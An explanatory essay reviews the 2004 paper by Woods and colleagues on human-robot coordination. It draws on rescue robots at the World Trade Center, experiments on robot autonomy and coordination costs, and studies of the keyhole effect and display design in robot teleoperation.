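# Woods, Tittle, Feil and Roesler on human-robot coordination (2004)

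## The paper and the rescue robots behind it

*Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations* is a nine-page article by David D. Woods, James Tittle, Magnus Feil and Axel Roesler of the Institute for Ergonomics at Ohio State University. It was published in May 2004 in Part C of the engineering journal *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics*. The four authors claim that developers of autonomous machines underestimate how much those machines must coordinate with people in complex real settings. They say machines are "brittle as literal minded agents", which keep using their internal model of a situation after it has stopped fitting. They also argue that people and machines differ fundamentally in how well they can coordinate with others.

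Human-robot coordination is the work people and robots do to fit their interdependent activities together. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, a book chapter, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), including Woods, argue that coordination among people depends on "interpredictability": each party has to foresee, at least roughly, what the others will do. Two people carrying a table downstairs manage this with glances and a word or two, but a person and a robot need some other means.

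The Ohio State group came to robots from cognitive systems engineering, the study of people and machines as one working system. If an airline crew loses track of what its autopilot is doing, an engineer of this school studies the whole cockpit, including the displays, the procedures and the habits the crew has built around them, rather than the pilots and the autopilot separately. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, credits Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory with the field's founding slogan, that people at work adapt to cope with complexity and surprise. Woods had been writing from this perspective since at least 1988. In the 1990s he worked with Nadine Sarter and Charles Billings on "automation surprises", cases in which automation does something its operators did not expect. He gave the presidential address of the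 Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in 1999.

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot directly and continuously from a distance, usually with a joystick and a camera feed. An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements for some time, and many robots fall between the two. Urban search and rescue means finding and freeing people trapped in collapsed buildings. Rescuers sometimes wait several hours for safety checks before they can start looking for survivors, according to *Human factors of semi-autonomous robots for urban search and rescue*, a University of Nottingham thesis, and a remote-controlled robot can go in while they wait. Teleoperation has remained in use since 2001. Every machine in *Robots in mine search and rescue operations*, a 2026 review, still needs a remote operator station with a control device, a video feed and an emergency stop.

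### Robots at the World Trade Center

The first known use of robots in urban search and rescue followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The fullest account is *Trial by Fire* (2004) by Robin Murphy, a roboticist who led the University of South Florida's team at the site. The newly formed Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR) responded within six hours. Its head, John Blitch, was a retired lieutenant colonel who until a few months earlier had managed a Pentagon programme on robots that fit in a backpack. Four teams worked under CRASAR during the rescue phase, which lasted until 21 September: Murphy's, one from the US Navy, and one each from the manufacturers iRobot and Foster-Miller. A fifth team, from the US Army, joined for the recovery phase and stayed until 2 October. Its leader, Platt, published his own account, *The Use of Robots as a Search Tool*, which Murphy considers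 inaccurate about the period before his team arrived.

Teams used only three robot models on the rubble pile during the rescue phase. Inuktun made two of them, the micro-Tracs and the shape-changing micro-VGTV. These were shoebox-sized tracked vehicles designed to inspect ducts and pipes, and a tether carried their power and signals. The third, Foster-Miller's Solem, was a wireless bomb-disposal robot that weighed 15 kg and moved more than six times as fast.

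The choice of robots depended largely on logistics. Federal rescue teams stayed at a convention centre four miles away and travelled by commercial bus, so they left behind any robot that fitted neither in the luggage bay nor on a seat. The federal task forces also turned down iRobot's Packbot, which would have moved better in larger voids, because it was obviously still an early prototype.

The teams used the robots to search for victims, find routes through the rubble that excavators could clear faster, inspect structures and detect hazardous materials. Most voids were less than a metre wide, and some were still on fire. A camera on a pole could see about 2 m into them, while the robots routinely went 5 to 20 m.

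People teleoperated all of these robots. Murphy attributes this to the unexpected complexity of the rubble, the limits of the sensors and the reluctance of users, but the Inuktuns and the Solem had no interface through which a computer could drive them anyway. Engineers had already written software for an earlier version of the Packbot that let a robot detect that it had flipped over and right itself, and other software that detected skin colour, heat and motion, but they could not easily transfer any of it to the new version.

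The pattern of use surprised Murphy. Rescuers called the robots out eight times between 11 and 21 September but used them on only four of those shifts, in eight voids. The robots spent an average of 6 minutes 44 seconds in a void, and always less than 25 minutes. On the night of 18 September, one group spent 13 minutes of a twelve-hour shift searching and most of the rest waiting. The robots were used so little mainly because safety conditions kept everybody off the pile, but many task forces also thought "robot" meant the large machines used by bomb squads. Rescuers walked away from the robots several times, until the robot crews learned to keep the machines powered up and to deliver a picture within two minutes of hearing "look here".

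Much of the work around the robots was unplanned. The tethers snagged, so one person had to manage the line while another drove. Mark Micire, a member of Murphy's team, later counted these interventions on the videotapes for a master's thesis. The tether handler pulled the line an average of 7.75 times per drop to prevent tangles and 9.25 times to help the robot climb or go deeper, a total of more than two actions a minute.

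The wireless Solem still had a safety rope. Seven minutes into its only run, it lost radio contact on the way back to the entrance. The crew pulled on the rope, but it broke, and nobody recovered the robot. A robot able to retrace its own path might have got out, so this episode counts somewhat against reading the deployment simply as a lesson in the limits of autonomy.

The robots found several sets of human remains and no survivors. They also passed over remains that nobody noticed. One camera view from inside a hollow steel beam showed a torso, a head and a hand. Many task force members watched it repeatedly but identified only the torso, and firefighters in Florida spotted the rest when they reviewed the tapes. Murphy attributes this to unaided human perception and fatigue. The keyhole effect, the difficulty of grasping a scene through a narrow camera view, probably made it worse.

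Murphy concludes that the robots "performed well overall", judging them mainly by whether rescuers accepted them. That standard is generous, and she ran one of the teams. When the article appeared three years later, no federal task force owned a rescue robot. Her detailed figures are more useful than her overall judgment.

### Casper and Murphy's study

Casper and Murphy (2003) used the same records as data for *Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response*, the first study of how people and robots work together in a real rescue. Jennifer Casper had gone to New York with the Florida team and wrote her master's thesis on the human side of the response.

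The team had taped the view from the robot's camera on every run and kept field notes, but someone recorded over the two runs of 12 September. The police did not allow filming of the surroundings. This leaves an awkward gap for a study of interaction, because the tapes show what the robot's camera saw and much less of the people crouched around the control unit.

Casper and Murphy later analysed this material and reported 17 findings about how the site and its conditions affected the interaction. The findings concern the skills that robots and people showed or lacked, the details of the search task, the social organisation of rescue work, and what information people passed on and when. Casper and Murphy also make 11 recommendations. They call for studies of group organisation and of users' confidence, interfaces that help an operator perceive, and formal models of the state of the robot,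 the state of the world and what anyone has already observed.

Murphy reports numbers on operator performance, most of them from Micire's companion thesis on the same tapes. Debris, mostly paper, blocked the camera for 18% of an average run. The robot was stranded on rubble or in the wrong configuration for the terrain 8.9% of the time. Experienced operators of the Inuktuns spent about a tenth of each run adjusting the headlights, although they knew the camera's automatic gain cancelled out any change. They said they were trying to do "something, anything" to see better.

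All of this rests on eight voids in a single disaster, which was unusual because the towers were mostly steel, while most commercial buildings are concrete. Neither the study nor the thesis could compare one way of organising the work with another. They show that certain troubles occurred in the field and roughly how much time some of them took, but not how common the troubles are elsewhere or which remedy would work. The study has still been influential. CRASAR's *Anniversary of 9/11 and human-robot interaction* ranks it among the field's most cited papers, though CRASAR is not a neutral judge.

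On 29 September 2001, while robots were still working in New York, Murphy presented the deployment at a California workshop on human-robot interaction. Woods sat on the steering committee, as Rogers and Murphy record in *Final Report for DARPA/NSF Study on Human-Robot Interaction*. One question the organisers sent out beforehand was who is responsible for failure, and how the answer should affect the interface. Two and a half years later, Murphy's article *Human-robot interaction in rescue robotics* appeared in the same journal issue as the Ohio State paper, and Woods and his co-authors named a law about shortfalls in robot autonomy after her.

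### Designs as hypotheses

The first word of the paper's title, "envisioning", refers to an argument Woods made in 2002. People who promote a new technology predict how it will change its users' work. Woods treats these predictions as hypotheses about people, technology and work, and he reports that researchers who observe the technology being introduced often find them quite wrong. A robot can therefore meet its specification and still not change the work as predicted, because the designer also guessed, perhaps without noticing, who would stand next to the robot, what they would need to know and how long they would wait for a picture.

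In *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics*, a CRASAR post for the fifteenth anniversary, Murphy recalls that before 2001, rescue robotics researchers assumed a robot should be an agent that is given a task, goes off to do it and comes back. They saw teleoperation as a stopgap until the software for autonomy was ready. She now holds that responders prefer teleoperation for almost every task, because disasters always bring a surprise and people want to see it live and change the plan. The New York deployment alone is weak evidence for that preference, since responders there had no autonomous robots to choose instead. But Murphy also draws on later experience, and by her count robots had worked at 49 more disasters by the time of the post.

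Woods also explains why the guesses go wrong. Organisations use the new capabilities of equipment to demand more, so the pace of work rises and its parts depend more tightly on one another. Practitioners still have to get results, so they invent workarounds. These hide the trouble from the designers, who then blame the occasional failure on human error. Woods calls one part of this pattern the law of stretched systems: any improvement gets used up in making work faster and more intense. His main illustration is a 1996 review of the Gulf War by Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner, who found that commanders used equipment meant to ease operators' burden to ask more of them.

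Woods traces many failed predictions to what he calls the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take a person's place while the rest of the work stays the same, only with better results. He argues that this is false because enlarging the machine's role changes people's roles and how they cooperate. He also thinks the belief wastes effort, since developers who hold it have to discover each of these changes by trial and error. At the World Trade Center, for example, a robot went where a camera on a pole could not, but the crew then needed someone to handle its tether.

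It is harder to say how far to trust the generalisation. Woods doesn't count how many predictions came true and how many failed, so "often" can't be read as a rate. He also says that he and his colleagues notice their laws through the consequences of breaking them, so their collection will contain more failures than quiet successes. It seems safer to read the substitution myth as a warning about what to check than as a forecast that any given machine will disappoint. Some researchers now try to check earlier. *A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human-Robot Coordination Strategies* (2025) offers a way to lay out what coordination a design will demand, and how that demand will change over time, before anyone builds the system.

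The 2004 paper sets an agenda. In their abstract, Woods and colleagues promise "a series of issues that demand innovation" and announce no controlled experiment. They want designers to support people in two roles: the robotic handler, who operates and looks after the robot, and the problem holder, who is responsible for the problem the robot was sent to help with. They ask for ways to overcome ambiguity in remote perception, the understanding of a distant place through a robot's sensors. They also want better tools for seeing what a robot is about to do and what might change its course, so that its partners meet fewer coordination surprises. The remaining issue is responsibility within teams of people and robots. The list tells designers where to expect problems, but field studies and experiments by others must determine how serious each problem is and whether any particular design relieves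 it.

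## Why more autonomy can require more coordination

The issues on that list rest on one argument. In their abstract, Woods and colleagues claim that machines are brittle and literal-minded and that people coordinate far better than machines do. The argument combines these claims with a third, that complex work keeps producing situations nobody planned for. When one comes up, a person has to notice that the machine's behaviour no longer fits, find out why and redirect it, often with few tools for the job because the designers expected the machine to cope.

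Klein and colleagues cite the 2004 paper for the conclusion that when a machine cannot take a full part in joint work, people have to compensate with their feel for nuance and their knowledge of the machine's shortcomings.

A cockpit study by Sarter and Woods, which Klein and colleagues retell, illustrates the literal-mindedness of automation. A pilot has programmed the autopilot for one runway, with altitude limits at several points on the way down. Air traffic control then switches the flight to another runway, and the pilot enters the change. The altitude limits still apply, and a human co-pilot would have kept them, but the software deletes them along with the old runway. This is not a fault in the ordinary sense, since the software is following its rule. The only cue is that two indications vanish from the display. In a simulator, 4 of 18 experienced pilots never noticed or never understood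 what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 could not recover before the aircraft broke a limit.

The claim about people rests on what Klein and colleagues call the "Basic Compact", in which people who work together agree, usually without saying so, to stay predictable, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. For example, if Bob follows Alice's car home from a party because he doesn't know the way, Alice slows down and gives up her complicated short cut. In 2004 Klein and colleagues judged that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into such an agreement, and that at best a machine might one day take part as a young child does. Their judgement was partly a forecast, and it is now more than twenty years old.

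### Norbert's Contrast and Murphy's Law

In 2002 Woods had already combined the claims about machines and people in a statement he named "Norbert's Contrast", after the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He wrote that artificial agents are "literal minded and disconnected from the world", while people are "context sensitive and have a stake in outcomes". He added that people and computers each tend to return to their own starting point unless someone outside keeps making an effort to prevent it.

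The contrast describes how machines behave by default, and designers can make a machine more sensitive to context if they work at it. This makes the claim more believable but harder to test, because whenever a machine handles a surprise well, a defender can credit its builders' effort.

Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues quote the 2004 paper's companion law for robots, "(Robin) Murphy's Law", in *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*. Under this law, any deployed robot "will fall short of the target level of autonomy", and the shortfall creates or worsens a lack of ways to coordinate with the problem holders. The second half of the law matters more. Engineers who build a robot to find its own way through rubble have little reason to give its operator a good view for steering or a display of the routes it has ruled out. When the robot gets stuck, the operator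 has to drive it with whatever controls happen to be there.

The law is too sweeping as worded because it covers every deployment. Developers also set the target level of autonomy themselves, so the law can hold simply because they aimed too high. It works better as a planning assumption.

Kruijff and colleagues ran into this problem while developing rescue robots with fire services in Germany and Italy. In a pilot in January 2011, firefighters who teleoperated a ground robot spent about half their time navigating. The researchers therefore gave the next robot more autonomy, expecting this to free the operator to look around. In December 2011 they tested it in a real tunnel, in a 25 m by 10 m area filled with smoke, debris and wrecked vehicles. Teams had 40 minutes to assess the scene. The operator could steer the robot manually or send it to a destination by voice, with a hidden experimenter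 standing in for the speech recogniser.

Every operator began with the robot in a highly autonomous mode and took back control after about 5 m, where the route became harder and many more objects came into view. The robot had often failed at an action or stopped partway through without adequate feedback. Kruijff and colleagues suggest that either the autonomous navigation was slow and unreliable, or the operators neither understood nor trusted it. The trial did not vary these separately, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Either way, the result fits Murphy's Law, because the autonomy fell short and the operators lacked the feedback they then needed.

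### What partners need from each other

Coordination costs are the time and attention partners use to monitor, predict, inform and redirect one another. Klein and colleagues list four kinds: waiting for a partner to finish, handing work over, continuing the wrong way for a while after the plan has changed, and taking longer to find the cause of a problem when several parties could be responsible. They compare coordination to a relay race, in which four runners commonly share 400 m. Twenty-four runners would be fresher, but they would lose more time in the handoffs than they gained.

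To keep these costs down, partners need observability, predictability and directability. Observability means that each partner can see what the other is doing and what state it is in. Predictability means that each can foresee roughly what the other will do next. Directability means that each can change what the other is doing when conditions or priorities change. *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* (IJtsma and Hargis, 2026) restates in this form the requirements of Klein and colleagues, which are interpredictability, common ground and directability. Common ground is the shared knowledge and assumptions that let a relay runner shout "stick" and be understood. Klein and colleagues treat observability as one of its supports.

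Autonomy makes a robot harder to observe, predict and direct. A person teleoperating a robot knows where it is heading because they are steering it. If the robot picks its own route, the operator gives fewer commands but has to find out what it chose, guess what it will do next and have a way to overrule it. Klein and colleagues also point out that making a machine more adaptable makes it less predictable. Autonomy therefore replaces one kind of work with another, and whether the total goes up depends on how easily the person can get information about the robot.

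In *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (2007), Kristen Stubbs, Pamela Hinds and David Wettergreen described such a swap in a two-year field study of people working with a remote science rover, where the obstacles to common ground changed with the rover's level of autonomy. In *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks* (2008), Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh tested a possible remedy, a software stand-in for the robot that gave users feedback on their plans before the robot carried them out. With the proxy, users performed an exploration task better and more efficiently, and they formed a more accurate idea of what the robot could do. The improvement seems to have come from giving users better information about the robot rather than from improving the robot itself.

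### Raising autonomy in an experiment

In *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues tested the trade-off directly with a computer game called Blocks World for Teams. A person and a software agent each control a simulated robot, and the two players have to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Players see only the blocks in the room they are in and cannot see each other, so they have to coordinate through messages.

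Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology each played with four versions of the agent. With the least autonomous version, the student made every decision for the agent and started every action, in effect driving two robots. The second version carried out most actions itself, but the student still made the decisions. The third also chose which room to search. The fourth decided everything, including whether to look for a block or deliver one.

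The researchers built the agent to make no mistakes. It remembered perfectly where it had been and what it had seen, and it used the strategy that most human players used, so that people would find it easy to follow. It reported only that it had finished an assigned task.

As predicted, students gave fewer commands and rated the agent less demanding to work with as its autonomy rose, but they also found it harder to tell what it was doing and what it would do next. Johnson and colleagues call this opacity.

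The prediction about performance had less support. Johnson and colleagues expected teams to get faster as autonomy rose and then slower again at the top level. The average times followed that pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20), which the researchers attributed to large variation between runs. They also note that the most autonomous agent was not the fastest for 83% of participants, or about 20 of the 24. This is weak evidence because there were four versions of the agent, so even if autonomy made no difference, the most autonomous one would fail to come first for about 75% of participants, or 18.

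Other measures give the hypothesis more support. Students found the doorway blocked by their partner much more often when the agent was fully autonomous. Teams lost or misplaced ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them at that level and three at the lowest. Teams also wasted time holding two blocks of the same colour. This happened almost only at the top level, partly because no other version of the agent could choose a block for itself. When asked which team had performed best, 63% of the students picked the third version and 17% picked the fourth. They also showed a significant preference for playing with the third version again. Their reasons included being able to anticipate the agent and keeping some control.

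The experiment shows fairly clearly that autonomy can reduce one burden while making a partner harder to follow. It does not show that full autonomy made teams slower. The researchers deliberately left out support such as announcements of the agent's plans, so the experiment also does not show how a fully autonomous agent with that support would affect a team.

### How old a plan can safely be

IJtsma and Hargis ask how much coordination a given division of work will require. Their paper, revised in November 2026, presents the later version of the network-based framework mentioned in section 1 as a way to check designs early. They work at Ohio State, as Woods and his co-authors did.

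Woods and colleagues draw the work as a network with two kinds of node. Functions are activities, such as planning a path. Resources are things a function uses or produces, such as the planned path. If the robot uses a resource that the operator produced, the two depend on each other at that point. The network also includes the work of coordinating, which most task diagrams leave out. The operator has to monitor the robot, project what it will do and redirect it, and each of these functions corresponds to one of the three needs above.

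The layout of the network already gives a rough forecast of how much coordination is needed. IJtsma and Hargis use a standard measure called modularity, which compares the number of links inside each partner's set of functions with the number expected by chance. A higher value means the partners can work more independently. In their example, an operator and a semi-autonomous ground robot share three functions: locating obstacles, working out the robot's position and planning its path. Modularity is highest, at 0.082, when the human does either the first two or all three. It is lowest, at −0.163, when the human only plans the path and the robot does the other two. On this measure, giving the robot those two functions should take more coordination than leaving all three to the human.

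They then simulate the robot driving through the debris of a nuclear plant after an earthquake. When the robot reaches a waypoint, it needs a planned path to choose the next one, and the simulation checks how old that path is. If the path is 25 seconds old and the limit is 20, somebody must replan before the robot moves on. Replanning needs a map of obstacles, and if the map is also too old, somebody must update it first. With a limit of 30 seconds, the robot would use the old path.

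IJtsma and Hargis varied the limit on the path's age from 0 to 70 seconds in steps of 5. They also varied the look-ahead distance, meaning how far ahead the partners could sense and plan, using nine values from 2.5 to 20 m. With 15 age limits and nine distances, there were 135 runs. One of the two runs they plot in detail has a limit of 100 seconds, which is outside the range they state. In each run, they counted how often one partner used information that the other had last updated, as a stand-in for the amount of communication.

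If the limit was too loose, the robot drove on an outdated path into an unsafe area, which is under-coordination. A limit tighter than necessary kept the robot safe but made the partners exchange more information than the job required, which is over-coordination. Each look-ahead distance has a minimum number of exchanges that avoids both problems, and this minimum falls as the distance grows.

A plan that reaches further ahead stays useful for longer. At half a metre per second, for example, a robot covers 2.5 m in 5 seconds but needs 40 seconds to cover 20 m. Dust or smoke that shortens the view therefore increases the need to coordinate just when the operator is likely to be busiest. However, each longer plan may take more thought.

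In the simulation both partners act instantly and without error. IJtsma and Hargis defend this assumption by arguing that a strategy that is hard for perfect agents will certainly be hard for real ones. That seems right, but a strategy that succeeds in the simulation could still fail with a tired operator and a delayed video feed. The count also treats a glance at a screen and a long radio conversation as one exchange each. The model therefore shows which strategies are feasible under its assumptions and how many exchanges they need relative to one another. It doesn't measure how real teams perform, and IJtsma and Hargis don't present it as a prediction.

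### Would a better robot remove the problem?

A robot builder could fairly object that much of this evidence describes poor robots. The operators in the tunnel took over from a slow machine that kept failing, and the loss of the Solem at the World Trade Center also supports the objection. In the simulation, seeing further ahead reduces the need for exchanges, so a better machine does require less coordination there. A robot that could do a whole job unaided would leave very little to coordinate.

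*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, which Woods wrote with Bradshaw, Hoffman and others, argues against the view that "all we need is more autonomy". But it concedes that minimising human involvement makes sense in some industrial jobs. It also describes a NASA control system for distant spacecraft, which engineers designed to run without people because signals from Earth would arrive too late to deal with an urgent problem.

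Language and vision models strengthen the builder's case. In 2004 Klein and colleagues illustrated the literal-mindedness of machines with an online route planner. It could find the fastest or shortest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on what the traveller already knows. A language model can interpret that request and ask which roads are familiar. The premise in its old form, that machines can't get past the wording of their instructions, no longer holds for all machines.

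A robot with such a model may also fail to notice that it has misread a situation, which is another form of brittleness. IJtsma and Hargis still write that autonomous systems often behave in brittle, literal-minded ways, but the study they cite dates from 1997. None of the experiments above used a robot built on language and vision models. A fair test would put such robots in situations their training did not cover and record whether they finish the task, and whether they notice the mismatch, stop and tell somebody. Until such a test is done, it seems best to treat the brittleness of current robots as an open question and see how much of the argument holds without assuming it.

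Much of the need for coordination remains even when the partners are fully competent. The agent in the blocks game never made a mistake, but people still lost track of it and met it in doorways. The simulated partners were also perfect, but they still had to exchange information because each used what the other produced. In these cases the need to coordinate came from how the work was divided, so a more competent partner would not have removed it.

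Bradshaw and colleagues add a distinction between self-sufficiency, what a machine can manage alone, and self-directedness, how far people let it act without outside control. Making a machine more self-sufficient does not automatically make it more self-directed. NASA did not fully use the autonomous abilities of its early Mars rovers because the consequences of a failure would have been too serious. Instead, a large team of engineers managed them closely. Even a machine that is capable and free to act can be hard for its partners to understand. Bradshaw and colleagues compare such a machine to a coworker who does everything perfectly alone but can't coordinate with anyone.

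Bradshaw and colleagues' evidence from practice is weaker than their reasoning. They point out that people had crucial roles in virtually all of the most challenging deployments up to 2013, including military drones, Mars rovers and disaster inspection robots. The robot builder would expect that too, because those machines were so limited. Bradshaw and colleagues reply that the joint work was, "or should have been", part of the mission, but this is more an argument about good design than an observation.

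The builder is probably right about work with a stable goal and a result that others can use as delivered, but rescue rarely meets those conditions. A robot's findings in a void matter only if they change what the rescuers do next, and the rescuers' priorities may change while the robot is still inside. A robot that drove itself perfectly would free its handler from steering, but the people outside would still have to tell it what to look for and interpret its pictures.

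## Seeing a distant place through a robot's camera

People understand a place less well through a robot's camera than they would by standing in it. In *Human-Robot Interface*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Haas and colleagues (2006) cite an experiment in which people who saw an environment on video were worse at keeping their bearings and identifying objects than people who walked through it. Drawing on Woods and colleagues, they explain that remote operators see the scene without having a body in it, so they misjudge how big things are and what the robot can do among them.

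The psychologist James Gibson coined the term "affordance" for what a place lets an agent do. A 45 cm gap lets through a robot 40 cm wide but not one 50 cm wide. The operator therefore has to judge the place by the robot's body rather than their own.

### What the picture leaves out

Robot handlers often describe the keyhole effect as looking through a "soda straw". The camera shows only a small part of the scene at a time, so the operator has to pan around to see what a person on the spot would see at a glance, and remember whatever has left the frame. At the World Trade Center, one robot got stuck on a metal rod, and its operator couldn't tell from the video what was wrong.

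The camera's height also causes trouble, because people judge heights partly against their own eye level and many rescue robots have cameras less than 30 cm above the ground. *Perceiving Aperture Widths During Teleoperation*, Butler's 2008 master's thesis at Clemson University, describes a 1987 experiment in which L. S. Mark attached 10 cm blocks to people's feet. At first they judged the highest seat they could use as if they were still their normal height. Their judgements improved over the trials, possibly because they walked around in the blocks between trials. A robot's operator doesn't walk on the distant floor, so they can't adjust in that way, although practice at driving may help.

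A flat picture also loses size and distance. Suppose, in an example not taken from the 2004 paper, that a gap spans 20 degrees of the camera's view. Its width is twice its distance multiplied by the tangent of 10 degrees, which is about 0.35 m if the gap is 1 m away and 0.71 m if it is 2 m away. A robot 0.5 m wide fits only in the second case. Both gaps look equally wide on the screen, so the operator cannot tell them apart from a single still image without something more, such as a brick of familiar size beside the gap or a measurement of the distance.

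Driving forward helps only if the operator knows how far the robot has moved. After half a metre, the near gap would have grown from 20 degrees to about 39, and the far one to about 26. An operator at a desk can't feel that movement as a person walking would. If the robot drove twice as fast towards a gap twice as wide and twice as far away, the gap would grow on the screen in exactly the same way.

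When you turn your head, you know why your view changed and in which direction. A robot's camera view may change without the viewer doing anything, because a track slipped, the software steered around something or a colleague moved the camera. They then have to work out what moved before they can interpret what they see.

### Judging whether the robot will fit

Several experiments at Clemson measured these errors. In one by Fune, Moore, Gomer and Pagano (2006), which Butler summarises, participants watched live video as a robot approached an opening and said whether the robot could pass through without touching the sides. The robot needed 58 cm. With the camera mounted low, as it commonly is on rescue robots, the narrowest opening that participants thought passable averaged about 48 cm. Raising the camera to either of two greater heights increased this average to about 51 cm, still about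 7 cm too narrow.

Butler's own experiment used almost the same ambiguity as the example above. Thirty-two students each watched 60 short videos of an opening, filmed from a robot made from a remote-controlled truck with a foam-board cover 39.5 cm wide. After each video, they moved a marker on a pulley to show how wide they thought the opening was. The openings spanned the same five visual angles at distances of 1, 2 and 3 m, so one that spanned 19.85 degrees could be 35, 70 or 105 cm wide. Half the students could see the front of the robot in the videos. The robot drove 2 m forward in half the videos and stood still in the rest.

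Although the three openings were equally wide on the screen, the students' estimates rose by about 0.77 cm for each extra centimetre of real width. Adding visual angle did not improve the prediction of their estimates. Whether the robot moved made no difference, but students who couldn't see it judged the openings about 5 cm wider than students who could see it. By Butler's fitted lines, a 35 cm opening looked about 35 cm wide with the robot in view and about 41 cm wide without it, so an operator who trusted the second figure would try to drive through and get stuck.

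The 5 cm difference is less certain than its significance level suggests. The analysis treated more than 1,800 judgements as independent, but they came from only 16 students in each group, so a few students who habitually guessed high could account for part of the difference.

Butler also suggests why the students did so well overall. They could compare the opening with the curtain above it and with the evenly spaced joints of a cinderblock wall beside the track. They had also learned beforehand that openings of equal width on the screen could differ in actual size. One student assumed that openings were larger when the robot was farther away, which was usually right in this design. The null result for motion is also doubtful, because every student saw both moving and still videos and may have carried over what they learned from one to the other. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory,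 participants who couldn't watch the robot's approach were unable to judge the width. Rubble has few regular joints or straight edges, so operators there would probably do worse than these students.

### A rescue drill and a simulated search

Burke, Murphy, Coovert and Riddle (2004) observed people and robots in a mock-up of a collapsed building during a rescue drill in Miami. Chen and colleagues report that the study covered 16 hours of drill time and assessed communication, teamwork and what operators knew about the robot's surroundings. Burke and her co-authors concluded that the information from the robot did not match the operators' mental model of the scene, and they suggested the keyhole effect as a possible reason. They collected their data opportunistically during a training exercise, so they couldn't change the camera to test whether the mismatch disappeared.

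*Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks, 2007) quotes Murphy's expert estimate that better mobility and navigation software can shorten a mission by no more than 25% unless operators also get help in understanding the robot's surroundings.

Time and collisions may be poor measures of the keyhole effect. In 2005, an Ohio State group built a simulated search and rescue task based on the World Trade Center response. Their pilot studies, described in *Overcoming the Keyhole in Human-Robot Coordination*, showed that traditional performance measures were inadequate for tasks of control and exploration, so they used a fractal measure of how tortuous the robot's path was.

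Such a measure describes how a path's measured length depends on the length of the ruler. A shorter ruler follows more of the bends in a path full of detours and small corrections, so the measured length increases, while a straight path measures the same with any ruler. The measured length is proportional to the ruler's length raised to the power 1 − D, where D is 1 for a straight line and approaches 2 for a path that nearly fills the floor. If halving the ruler makes the measured length 20% longer, D is about 1.26.

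The group used this measure to test displays designed to help people perceive affordances. A high value may mean that the operator kept backtracking, but a careful search of a cluttered room also follows a winding path. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing operators who search the same place for the same thing.

The group wanted to improve functional presence, the ability to perceive and act at a distance as the task requires. An operator can have it without feeling that they are there. Chen and colleagues give an example from Hughes and Lewis (2004), who found that people searched better with a separate camera they could turn independently of the robot. Hughes and Lewis also proposed a second screen showing a view that a sensor would choose. This might draw attention to something the operator had missed, but it would also give them another viewpoint they had not chosen.

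### Combining video, map and robot position

Conventional displays show the video in one window and the map in another, so the operator has to relate the two mentally. Nielsen and colleagues built a display that combines them. It turns the robot's range readings into a 3-D scene and places a model of the robot in it at the same scale. The live video appears on a panel in front of the model, in the direction the camera is pointing. The operator views the scene from above and behind the robot, and can directly compare the robot's width with the width of a gap.

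They compared this display with separate windows in a series of experiments. In the first, eight people drove a real robot, more than 700 m away, around cardboard boxes. The drivers took an average of 553 seconds with separate windows and 270 seconds with the combined display, and total collisions fell from 83 to 6. When 32 people drove a simulated robot, the combined display saved much less time, 15%.

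In another experiment, 60 visitors to a science museum explored a simulated room, half with each display. Nine people with the combined display got the robot stuck and couldn't finish, compared with 17 with separate windows. Among those who finished, people with the combined display took about a third less time. That comparison may understate the benefit, since it leaves out more of the weaker drivers from the group with separate windows.

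An experiment with a movable camera shows most clearly that the display's layout matters as well as the camera. Four groups of 44 people drove through a simulated maze and looked for flags at the ends of side corridors. With separate windows, people averaged 249 seconds with a fixed camera and 250 with one that could pan, tilt and zoom. With the combined display, the movable camera cut the average from 181 to 157 seconds. Drivers with separate windows typically stopped at each junction, turned the camera, recentred it and drove on. Those with the combined display generally kept moving, presumably because they could see where the camera was pointing relative to the robot.

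Extra information can even slow operators down. When 24 people drove through simulated mazes with the map and video in separate windows, they were slower with both than with the map alone. With the combined display, adding the video did not slow them down. Nielsen and colleagues hypothesize that separate windows compete for the operator's attention, but they say this needs more study.

The advantage shrank when the job involved more looking. In a final test, 18 people searched a simulated cave and a real university building. They identified more places in the cave with the combined display (21.1 against 18.1), but in the building the display made no significant difference to the number of objects they found or the total time. All these environments were essentially flat. In a collapsed building the robot may have to climb, and a map that assumes a level floor would miss much of what could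 trap it.

### What newer sensors and displays have solved

Better sensors can largely solve the 20-degree gap problem. If a laser scanner or a pair of cameras measures the distance, software can calculate the width. *Real-time Photorealistic Mapping for Situational Awareness in Robot Teleoperation* (2025) describes a system that builds a photorealistic 3-D map of an unknown site while the operator works. The map shows a model of the robot at its current and target positions. The operator still learns the layout only as the robot explores it.

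Sensors can also cover blind spots. Priyadarshan, Pericu and colleagues (2026), in *An XR-Based System for Enhanced Spatial Awareness in Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, had 20 people wear a headset and drive a robot through an indoor obstacle course. They drove with front and rear cameras only, with the cameras and a laser map, and with the cameras, the map and vibration in the hand controller on the side of the nearest obstacle.

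| What the driver had | Average time | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 56.0 s | 0.75 |
| Cameras and map | 44.7 s | 0.20 |
| Cameras, map and vibration | 41.9 s | 0.30 |

These averages come from totals of 15, 4 and 6 collisions, and one driver had 6 of the 15. The map probably helped, but the difference between 4 and 6 is too small to interpret. The obstacles also stayed in the same places, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The map was two-dimensional and could miss obstacles above or below the height of the scan, such as an overhanging table top.

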